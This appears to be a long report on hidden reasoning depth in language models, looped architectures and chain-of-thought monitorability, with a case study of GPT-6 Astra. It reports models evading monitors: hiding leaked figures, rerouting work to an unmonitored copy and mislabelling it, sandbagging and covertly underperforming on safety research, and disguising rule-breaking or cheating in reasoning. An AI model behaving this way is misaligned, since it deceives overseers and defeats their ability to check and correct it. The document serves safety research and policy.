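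The Chinese model Kimi K3 uses a modified form of DeltaNet. A DeltaNet's state is a table of numbers, and each update multiplies it by another table. Updates still merge in pairs, but each merge takes several rounds. If the tables are 128 numbers wide, a merge takes about eight rounds, so 1,024 tokens take about 80 rounds instead of ten.

Developers usually run both kinds of model one token at a time, as they would a classical recurrent network. The depth is still moderate, because depth is defined by the shallowest circuit that gives the same result. If a few rounds of merging can replace 1,000 updates, those updates can't contain 1,000 steps of reasoning that must be done one after another.

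### Diffusion, memory and learning while running

The opaque serial depth of a text diffusion model depends on what it passes from one round to the next. In LLaDA and Dream, two models from 2025, each round receives only the tokens from the round before. If we count those tokens as readable, the model's opaque serial depth is that of a single round, however many rounds it runs. DiffusionGemma also passes on activations, which is why its depth depends so heavily on whether we count its intermediate states as readable.

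Redwood Research suspects that even the token-only kind would be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought, because a draft can change in hundreds of places at once and the half-finished versions are likely to look garbled. Depth doesn't measure this difficulty, so Redwood suggests that a stricter definition could also limit how much a model may write per pass. Redwood would accept a sentence at a time but would worry about 10,000 tokens.

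Storing memory as activations adds to the serial depth of a model's hidden reasoning, while storing it as text does not. If a model reads stored activations back, works on them and stores the result, the hidden chain can continue for as long as the model is in use, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that no formula based on layers, tokens and width can bound it. If an assistant with a forward pass of depth 5,000 did this once a day, the chain could reach a depth of about 1.8 million after a year. Redwood Research is somewhat less concerned about this slow cycle than about one that runs with every token, but still counts it in full.

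A model could also store results in its own weights. In test-time training, a model keeps learning while it works on a task, so what its top layer computes can change its lower layers and affect the next token. Redwood Research counts these updates towards opaque serial depth, though ordinary training between tasks doesn't count. It worries most about versions in which earlier training has optimised the updates to help with the rest of the task, since a model could then learn to store information in its weights that people can't read.

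Several copies of a model could also exchange activations instead of text messages. This might not make the hidden chain much longer than in a single recurrent model, but it would let the copies work together without producing any text. Redwood Research therefore proposes measuring both the total amount and the depth of hidden computation in such a system. It argues that switching to recurrent models might take a lot of research, but connecting them afterwards could be easy.

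### What hidden steps cost in training

Despite the promise of these designs, nearly all leading models still reason in text. One reason is that text is efficient to train on, because a transformer can process a whole written solution in parallel. If 1,000 continuous thoughts replace the text, the model must compute each thought before it can start the next. Training a 60-layer model on each solution then takes 60,000 sequential layer steps instead of 60, and most of a parallel chip sits idle.

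Wang and colleagues get around this with an approximation. In a first pass, the model processes the whole text in parallel without feedback. The software then combines each token's top-layer activations with the next token and runs the model again, still in parallel. In this second pass, "flows" receives the hidden state that the first pass computed for "Danube". In a third pass, the token after "flows" receives a state that already includes that feedback. After k passes, feedback has travelled k − 1 tokens.

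To save computation, they used a single pass for the first 75% of training, then two passes for 22% and three for the last 3%. The total cost was

0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28

times that of ordinary training. The small share of three-pass training turned out to be essential. With two passes at most, the model's predictions deteriorated when the feedback ran for longer than it had in training, but with the third pass they stayed stable for 1,000 rounds of feedback.

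The same experiments suggest that the model used very little of its additional depth. Wang and colleagues took four answers to maths problems, averaging 420 tokens, that a model had written with feedback from each token to the next. They tried to reconstruct the model's activations from the text alone in a few parallel passes. After three passes, the reconstruction predicted the same next token as the original run 99.88% of the time. If three passes can replace a chain of several hundred steps, the model can't have relied much on long hidden chains. This fits the parallelism tradeoff that Merrill and Sabharwal suspected, since the approximation makes training efficient only as long as a few passes come close to the full sequential computation. Later training could change this, for example if it rewarded the model for correct answers while the feedback ran through thousands of tokens.

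Feedback also complicates reinforcement learning, where developers often calculate how likely one version of a model would have been to write an answer that another version wrote. Without feedback, one parallel pass gives all the probabilities. With feedback, each probability also depends on the hidden state before it, so an exact calculation has to go token by token. Wang and colleagues suggest using a few parallel passes here too, or reusing the hidden states from the original answer, but they haven't trained a model with either method.

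Looped models avoid most of these problems, because they finish all their loops for a token without waiting for earlier tokens to finish theirs. But they are awkward to train at the largest scale. Developers of very large models put successive groups of layers on different chips and pass batches of text from chip to chip, as on an assembly line. In a looped model, each batch has to return to a chip that is already working on the next one. Liu et al. (2026) give this conflict as the reason looped models are hard to scale. They instead add computation by making the input longer, which existing training systems can handle easily.

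Xiong and colleagues tested whether feedback improves models enough to justify the extra computation. Their method required about 25% more computation in training, and it improved models with up to four billion parameters. The largest model's average score on 17 tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0%. Using the extra computation to train a larger ordinary model would have helped about as much. But feedback reduced the need for training text. An ordinary model of the same size needed 1.38 times as much text to match the smallest of their models with feedback. Developers who are short of good text, or who need a model to fit on a small device, may therefore have a reason to use feedback even if it saves no computation.

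### The accuracy gap above a billion parameters

Latent reasoning has also been less accurate than written reasoning in all but the smallest models. Fan and colleagues compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and tested looping as a remedy. The percentages of correct answers are below. CODI with SIM-CoT is an earlier method that produces hidden thoughts one at a time, as Coconut does, and LOTUS is Fan and colleagues' own method.

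| Model | No reasoning | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 19.1 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3 | 62.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

The earlier method matches written reasoning in the smallest model but falls 9.2 points behind in the largest. KaVa, another latent method, showed a similar trend, with a gap that grew from 1.9 to 5.8 points. Fan and colleagues attribute the gaps to a lack of guidance. A model that learns from written solutions gets a target for every token, while one that learns to reason in activations often gets only the final answer or some indirect signal, so its hidden reasoning can drift away from useful computation.

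LOTUS places 150 empty positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, with one block for each step of a solution. It runs the whole model over all these positions several times, refining them together. In training, the final activations at each position have to predict the matching token of a written solution. In use, the model gives its answer without writing these tokens out.

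Without the written solutions as targets, the three-billion-parameter LOTUS model scored 63.3%, about as well as the earlier method. The number of loops mattered even more: models trained with two, four and six loops scored 14.6%, 52.6% and 70.0%. Running a seventh loop on the six-loop model lowered its score slightly, so LOTUS, unlike Inkling, didn't gain from running more loops than it was trained with.

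The main practical benefit was speed. LOTUS took 133 milliseconds to reason about a question, compared with 339 for written reasoning in compact formulas. When the written solutions used full sentences, written reasoning took 964 milliseconds and LOTUS took 141, with almost the same accuracy (68.1% against 68.4%). A company that serves millions of users would find such savings attractive, regardless of the effect on monitoring.

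Hidden reasoning is therefore catching up with written reasoning, at least for small models and short problems. Six steps are enough for 99% of GSM8K questions, and nobody knows whether LOTUS would work for reasoning that takes thousands. LOTUS also learns from written solutions, so it can shorten known ways of reasoning more easily than it can discover new ones. And it nearly matched written reasoning with only seven or eight passes through the network before the answer, so the result is little evidence of how well the much longer hidden chains that Coconut allows would work.

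Feedback has worked well at a similar scale. After training on instructions, one of Wang and colleagues' billion-parameter models with feedback answered 73.1% of GSM8K questions correctly when it read each question twice. An ordinary model trained on the same amount of text scored 68.4%, and one trained on two and a half times as much scored 70.1%. The model with feedback took 1.5 times as much computation to train as an ordinary model on the same text.

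The designs that raise depth only moderately have spread furthest. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) notes that looped models have begun to scale to general-purpose language modelling. Inkling has 26 billion parameters, and Kimi K3, with its DeltaNet layers, has 2.8 trillion. The largest model in the experiments with full feedback from token to token had four billion parameters. None of those experiments showed a model benefiting from thousands of hidden steps in a row.

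## GPT-6 Astra as a test of the argument

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said the same day that it was harder to monitor than its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days earlier, the technology publication The Information had reported that Astra was a looped transformer. If the loops made Astra harder to monitor, Astra would be the clearest case so far of extra depth weakening oversight. But Astra also differs from Sol in its training and general ability, and OpenAI hasn't published Astra's design.

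### What OpenAI has confirmed

The Information's claim about looping comes from an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), this person said OpenAI was using "recurrent depth", another name for looping. *OpenAI新模型“Astra”*, a Chinese summary of the report by 董 (Dong Jing), adds that OpenAI was keeping the number of loops low so that the chain of thought would stay visible.

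Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra uses loops, and when Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to his post. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. That would confirm the looping, but it is Kahn's paraphrase rather than a direct quotation. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's reporting and says it didn't intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning.

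The depth figure covers a range from half to twice GPT-4's depth, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. Astra could be four times as deep as its predecessor, Sol, if Sol is half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra is twice as deep. We also don't know whether Pachocki was counting layers or smaller operations, or whether he assumed a typical number of loops or the maximum.

Even so, the statement seems to rule out the designs that worry safety researchers most, such as Coconut, which can make the hidden chain a thousand times as long.

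### Shorter chains of thought

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for Astra and Sol on Guan and colleagues' monitorability evaluations, with Sol as the monitor for both. When the monitor read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed for longer chains. It also did worse on Astra for most lengths when it could read everything, including commands and their results. When it saw only actions and answers, it did better on Astra.

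Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less than Sol, and it more often left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty. The gap largely closed in three evaluations when both models wrote longer chains of thought of equal length, but not in two others. One of those two used health questions in which the patient offered an opinion. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the opinion. Similarly, Qwen3-8B's diagnoses depended on facts that it almost never gave as reasons.

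OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra being less inclined to put its reasoning into words and having less need to. Extra depth could explain the reduced need, since a model that can do more in one pass can write less of its reasoning down. It is harder to see how extra depth would change the way a model describes what it is doing. In coding tasks that a model could complete only by breaking a rule, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation.

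Astra's better score with the action-only monitor is partly misleading. In one sabotage test, both models smuggled the same confidential figures out of a document. Sol used acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments. The monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures less well.

### When Astra tries to evade a monitor

OpenAI also measured how well the models could control or hide their reasoning when told to. The first and third rows below come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before its release.

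| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT time horizon on maths problems | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Chains of 750–1,250 tokens that follow an instruction about how to write them | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The institute's own test of following such instructions | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberately wrong answers that a chain-of-thought monitor catches when the model tries to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

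The instructions in the second row include requests to alternate capital and lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. In one case, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except a trivia question. Astra filled its chain of thought with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered the question correctly.

The last row comes from a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. OpenAI told the models to do badly on purpose, and both lowered their scores from 84.8% to 68.9%. Astra could usually do this without revealing it in its chain of thought. Choosing a wrong answer requires hardly any planning, so we wouldn't expect limited depth to force a model to write that planning down.

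Limited depth should matter much more when the hidden task is long. OpenAI had Astra work on a software project while secretly solving a maths problem and hiding the answer in its code. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could read everything always detected the maths. This is the best evidence in the system card for the argument from necessity. However, the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant maths, which is probably easier to recognise than sabotage within related engineering work.

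In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy storage system. When the prompt didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When the prompt mentioned such a monitor, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning effort had no chain of thought. Astra could still proceed step by step, because it could use the result of each command to choose the next one. A monitor that also read the commands and results caught every attack.

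A monitor can miss sabotage even when it has access to everything. In one sabotage test, Astra rerouted a request to an unmonitored copy of a model while doing real benchmark work, and described the change as a permitted test. The monitor read the description and the commands but didn't rate them as suspicious enough to flag.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra had also covertly done worse work on some safety research, and that its monitors had mostly missed this. No one has shown that this is linked to the model's depth.

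### Questions with up to six lookups

The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of its maths problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9-minute horizon. An outside researcher reduced this risk by writing new multi-hop questions. The researcher gave Astra and Sol 24 prompts at least 20 times each and asked for an immediate answer with no working. OpenAI's interface showed zero reasoning tokens every time. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

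Four of the questions ask for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and each question identifies the city less directly than the one before.

| How the question identifies the city | Lookups | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
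| As the national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Astra may have skipped some lookups. Few inventors have a capital's airport named after them, so it could have guessed the inventor without working out the city. If it had, the first few steps shouldn't have mattered much, but its accuracy fell as the researcher added them. The 20% in the last row is weak evidence, because most surnames have four to nine letters, so a guess among the six corresponding elements would be right about one time in six. The 70% and 62% are more convincing. In Greenblatt's earlier tests, which used other questions, no model did much better than chance on four hops.

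Someone who knew all the facts could probably answer even the hardest version in under two minutes, yet Astra usually got it wrong. It could solve maths problems that would take a person half an hour, so we can't infer how many dependent steps it can take from its horizon in human minutes.

The researcher suspected that looping is especially useful for this kind of question. An ordinary model can't look up a country's capital if it identifies the country only after the layers in which it can do the lookup. A looped model sends the activations back through those layers with the country already identified, so it might answer questions that an ordinary model of the same depth would miss. The gains that Biran and colleagues got by copying activations back to an earlier layer make this plausible.

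### Astra and the perplexity trend

OpenAI's main explanation for the improvement in unwritten reasoning is that newer models predict text better. Whether Astra follows the trend that Pachocki and colleagues reported in November depends on which models we use to fit the trend line.

In December, draganover compared Astra with a trend line fitted only to earlier models. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of that analysis, puts Astra about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark. (A standard deviation here is roughly the typical distance between the earlier models and the line.) GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was about 8 standard deviations above the line on another benchmark. OpenAI included Astra when fitting its trend line, which makes Astra appear to be on trend.

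Both can be true, because an unusual model pulls the fitted line towards itself. Suppose we fit a line to five earlier models, evenly spaced in perplexity, then refit it with Astra as the sixth and best. The gap between Astra and the line shrinks by about half, and the remaining gap adds to the measured scatter. With six models, none can be more than two standard deviations from a line fitted to all six, no matter how unusual it is. The effect is weaker with more models, but a fit that includes Astra is still a poor test of whether Astra is exceptional.

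However, a gap of 6.6 standard deviations is less extraordinary when the scatter is estimated from only a few models. If the scatter followed a bell curve that we knew exactly, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 50 billion cases. With the scatter estimated from seven earlier models, it would arise about once in 1,700. That is still rare enough to suggest that something other than perplexity helped Astra. Looping is an obvious candidate, but so are changes in later training and test questions that leaked into the training data. GPT-6.2 Astra provides little independent evidence, because it may share whatever made Astra unusual.

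### A precedent or a bounded change

Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He worried mainly about what would come next. A developer may be able to make a looped model deeper just by running more loops, as Inkling's gains up to ten loops suggest. A company under competitive pressure could add a few loops at a time, and each increase would look small.

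Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Kahn found that several experts were more alarmed about OpenAI making the technique normal than about Astra itself. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had relied heavily on chains of thought to reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face.

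If Greenblatt and Kokotajlo are right, we should see more companies using loops, and more loops per model. Inkling came out two months after Astra, but the technique was already spreading, since Nanbeige's looped model came out in July, before the report. Neither model normally uses more than three loops. Nanbeige's developers found that additional loops hardly helped. If the same is true of much larger models, developers will have little reason to use dozens of loops.

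Pachocki's case for a bounded change looks stronger when we compare Astra with ordinary growth in depth. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra. If its successors had deepened by 22% a year, the rate estimated for open models, their depth would have roughly doubled by then (1.22^3.5 ≈ 2). Astra may therefore be no deeper than an ordinary transformer would have become by 2026. It also still could not hide long calculations from a monitor.

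Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He should therefore expect monitorability to keep falling even in models that are no deeper than Astra. If OpenAI held depth constant for a generation and monitorability stopped falling, that would be evidence against his view.

The weak point in his argument is that doubling a model's depth may have a large effect. One estimate from open models is that the no-CoT horizon doubles when the number of layers increases by a factor of 1.3. At that rate, a model with twice as many layers would have about six times the horizon, which would account for most of the difference between Sol's 3.6 minutes and Astra's 30.9. The exact number is uncertain, and deeper models are often better trained as well. But we can't infer from a modest increase in depth that the increase in unwritten reasoning was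 modest.

### More layers or better training

Raschka argues that a larger ordinary model would have much the same effect as a looped one. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, needs about 80% more tokens to perform equally well, but few people would conclude from this that Sol's reasoning is hidden.

OpenAI's earlier experiment with models of different sizes supports part of this argument, since larger models were harder to monitor at the same level of ability. This suggests that ordinary scaling also weakens monitoring, so looping may not be unusual in this respect. Raschka's view implies that an ordinary model with as many layer steps as Astra, trained in the same way, would be about as good at unwritten reasoning. But if looped models benefit from a second chance to look up facts, the ordinary model should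 do worse on multi-hop questions.

Raschka also thinks that better training methods and data contributed more to Astra's overall performance than looping did. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, similarly attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture changes or direct training on the chain of thought. He reported that Astra's control over its chain of thought had increased during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models.

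Training is the best explanation for the results on controllability. A model doesn't need a long hidden chain of reasoning to alternate capital and lowercase letters. Pachocki and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase this kind of control.

Astra's position above the perplexity trend is harder to explain by training, because better data and methods in the first stage of training should mostly lower perplexity, which the trend already takes into account. Later training could still have taught Astra to make better use of its layers. The same study found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT capability, but OpenAI hasn't publicly identified looping as the cause of Astra's gain.

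### Training the same model without loops

OpenAI could test these explanations by training two more versions of Astra on the same data. One would have the same layers but run them only once. The other would have no loops but enough extra layers to match Astra's depth. Training either at full size would be expensive, but a family of smaller models might be enough.

| Result on tasks without written reasoning | Most likely explanation |
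|---|---|
| The version without loops or extra layers matches Astra | Training and data |
| Only the version with extra layers matches Astra | Depth, whether from loops or ordinary layers |
| Astra beats both versions | Something specific to loops, such as a second chance to look up facts |

OpenAI could also run Astra itself with more loops than it normally uses. If Astra's no-CoT horizon kept rising, Greenblatt's concern about what comes next would be much more serious. If it levelled off after one or two more loops, developers would have less to gain from adding more.

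Inkling allows a rough guess in the meantime. Its no-CoT horizon was about 2.3 times as long with three loops as with one. If looping helped Astra by the same factor, Astra's horizon without looping would be about 13 minutes, still almost four times as long as Sol's. Looping would then explain a substantial part of the jump, but less than half of it, counted in doublings. This estimate could be too high or too low. Inkling is far smaller than Astra and may use a different number of loops. It also learned to rely on its loops in training, so running it with only one may make it look worse than a model trained without looping.

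OpenAI could resolve some of the uncertainty by publishing more about the design. The typical and maximum number of loops would show how much further OpenAI could increase the number. The depth at Astra's full text length would show whether any hidden computation continues from token to token. If each loop has its own cache, going from 1,000 tokens to a million should increase the depth by only about a tenth, because the sums in attention need ten more rounds. If the loops share a cache, the depth could grow almost in proportion to the length of the text, and the factor of two might not hold for an agent that works for hours.

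## What would keep AI reasoning readable

Limited depth forces a model to put long reasoning into text, but it doesn't keep the text informative. In a 2025 talk, Korbak named four things that could end readable reasoning: models could shift towards latent reasoning, the text could drift away from ordinary English, developers could train it to look good, or training aimed at something else could change it as a side effect. Only the first would show up in a model's opaque serial depth. All four depend partly on developers' choices.

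### Training pressure on the text

If a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought reveals a plan to cheat on a task, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The training rewards both equally.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms connected with cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Someone who counted only those terms would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If it took 1,000 shortcuts at the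 start, 112 of them were unmentioned. A 26% rise would bring the total to 1,260, of which about 459 would be unmentioned.

In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run with the penalty was small and didn't contribute to any released model, and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. But the drop happened without any change in the model's depth.

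OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025. In *CoT Monitoring*, its researchers added a monitor of the chain of thought to the training reward for coding agents. The agents became more capable and better behaved after a little of this training, but with more of it they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. OpenAI and Google therefore try not to grade chains of thought in training.

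Developers have found it difficult to guarantee that the chain of thought stays hidden from graders during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6. OpenAI later ran a new automated scan and found that graders had access to the chain of thought in some of the training for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reports no clear loss of monitorability but can't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

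OpenAI's checks could miss such effects even if they were important. Graders that could see the model's reasoning scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to their scores, and the model's monitorability score stayed about the same. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* accepts this as fairly good evidence, enough to remove about 80% of the additional concern. But suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of the graded episodes, and the graders marked it down only then. The penalty would affect about 15 in every million training episodes, too few to change the average scores, yet the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals. The review puts the probability of something like this at perhaps 3%. The model's reasoning would probably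 still reveal an attempt to do damage, but OpenAI would have lost an early warning.

### Side effects of ordinary training

Hiding the chain of thought from the graders doesn't fully protect it. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Drori, Marks and colleagues trained models against monitors that saw only the output, and found that the reasoning could still become less honest. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The paper proposes two changes to training that gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than the usual method.

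The KL penalty, which developers often add to training, may also affect whether a model's reasoning matches its actions. It discourages a model from moving far from the way it wrote before the training began. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute told models about flaws in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit the flaws. The models learned to exploit them anyway. The one trained with a KL penalty gave reasoning that didn't match its actions, while the one trained without it reasoned openly. The penalty may have pulled the text back towards innocent reasoning while the reward kept pushing the actions towards cheating. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could also be due to chance.

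Training for correct results can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can have this effect, and links it to the model settling on a narrower set of reasoning patterns. The gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and training with longer texts could reduce them even as performance improved. Monitorability was also consistently lower on harder test tasks. This seems to conflict with Korbak's view that faithfulness rises with difficulty, but the two findings may concern different properties, since a long chain of thought can contain everything the model relied on and still be harder for a monitor to interpret.

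OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, and Redwood's review points out that the new models could also inherit misleading reasoning. A developer that has fixed its grading software might therefore still be training on text from models affected by the original mistake.

### How well models control their own reasoning

To mislead a monitor, a model must be able to shape its chain of thought deliberately. This ability looked weak in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about how to write the reasoning. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but still did not correct it.

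Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but models scored lower the longer they reasoned. Reinforcement learning also seemed to help overseers, since one small open model's score fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

That soon changed. GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions most of the time, and its control had increased during reinforcement learning, whereas the small open model's had decreased. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had even stronger control, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet. Developers therefore have to test each new model rather than assume it will resemble the last one. OpenAI now publishes the scores in its system cards,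 the reports it issues with new models.

The tests measure whether a model can follow a user's instruction, so a high score doesn't mean that it hides anything. A misaligned model would have to decide for itself to conceal something and know what a monitor would look for. But a low score was one of the better reasons to trust a model's written reasoning, and some leading models no longer score low.

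### Rewarding informative reasoning

If training can make a chain of thought less informative, it may also be able to make it more so. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start from mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If C is the chain of thought and Y is whatever the monitor wants to know about the output, then

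I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before reading the text and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a model cheats on half of its coding tasks. Before reading anything, we have one bit of uncertainty about each task. If the text lets an ideal reader judge correctly nine times out of ten, whichever way the judgement goes, about 0.47 bits remain, so the text provides 0.53 bits. If the model writes the same kind of text whether or not it cheats, the text provides nothing and no monitor can do better than guess.

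Anwar and colleagues show that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. A real monitor may fail to extract information in the text, for example because the model uses an unfamiliar shorthand. It may also extract the right facts but draw the wrong conclusion. For example, it might detect that a model copied the expected test result into its code but not flag this because its instructions were to look for malice. A better monitor would fix either problem without any change to the model.

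They also find that training can systematically improve monitorability. One of their methods uses an oracle, a source of the truth about each case, and rewards the reasoning according to how accurately a monitor can judge the case from it. The model therefore gains reward when its reasoning reveals what it did, including any shortcut, whereas the model in Google's accidental run lost reward for revealing one.

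The method requires cases where the developer already knows the truth, but the most worrying misbehaviour is the kind nobody has identified. A model might learn to reveal only the kinds of cheating that appear in training. If the model and the monitor were both learning, they could also develop a private signal, because a code word for cheating carries as much information as a sentence about it. Keeping the monitor fixed should make that less likely. The method also trains the chain of thought directly, which most developers now try to avoid.

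*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes teaching a model to stop a forward pass early when the next token is easy to predict, which doesn't require grading the text's content. If a 60-layer model often stopped after 20 layers, it would have less room for unwritten reasoning on those tokens and might have to write more. But the proposal doesn't lower the model's maximum depth, and the model might also learn when to keep using all its layers.

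### What developers have agreed to, and what others ask of them

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) recommends four norms for developers: publishing evaluations of monitorability, not training chains of thought to look nice, preferring architectures that need written text for serial reasoning, and treating monitorability as a safety feature when choosing algorithms and data. It does not recommend that companies publish raw chains of thought, because publication would put them under pressure to tidy up the text.

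The norms on training and architecture apply only "all else equal", which is rarely the case, since developers consider new architectures because they are cheaper or more capable. The brief says a developer might turn down a slight gain in capability that made the reasoning much less legible. It doesn't say what to do about a large gain with a moderate loss of legibility, which is harder to decide and more likely to arise. The brief also allows exceptions to the norms for methods that might improve safety by grading each step of the reasoning.

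For the UK AI Security Institute's *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. They examined five sources of information about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its activations, its memory, and training that encourages it to be honest. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. They want developers to report changes that affect oversight, design systems that preserve overseers' access, and invest in newer techniques in case the current ones fail. Memory matters for oversight because an agent that keeps its notes as text leaves a record to investigate after an incident, while one that stores activations may not.

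In Europe, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, now receives some of this information. Korbak and colleagues asked developers in 2025 to report monitorability and consider how their decisions affect it. The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI that companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the code turns such reporting into a filing to the AI Office. A filing lets a company describe a loss of monitorability without telling its competitors. But the scores alone don't show why monitorability fell, so officials who saw nothing else couldn't tell whether the next model was likely to be worse.

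Under Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), companies would report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes prototypes that never leave the company, because a new architecture would appear in them first. Companies would also report whether their agents exchange activations or share parts of a KV cache.

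Redwood asks each company to publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture is safe to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It doesn't propose a maximum depth, which would be easier to enforce but would count harmless arithmetic like that in DeepSeek-V4-Pro the same as extra reasoning.

Companies would run stress tests about every six months to find out what a given depth means in practice. In each test, researchers give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then measure how often it completes the secret task without a monitor noticing. They would also train some copies of the model to evade the monitor, because a model might otherwise do badly on purpose. Outside experts would see the full results and run their own experiments.

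### Checking depth from outside

A company whose model is deeper than its rivals' models has a reason to understate the depth, and outsiders can't reliably infer it from the product. For example, a model that runs its 60 layers twice takes twice as many steps per token as one that runs them once, but it generates text at the same speed if its chip runs each step twice as fast.

Redwood suggests that auditors could verify a company's report without seeing the model's architecture. They would interview employees, who could also report false statements directly to them. Hundreds of people may know roughly how a leading model works, so lying would be risky. Honest mistakes are more likely, and employees can't report a mistake that nobody has noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI both exposed chains of thought to their graders for some time before anyone noticed.

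The published figure also has to describe the model people use. Operators of a looped model can add loops or change how the cache works after the model is trained, so auditors would have to check the software that runs it and recheck that software whenever it changes.

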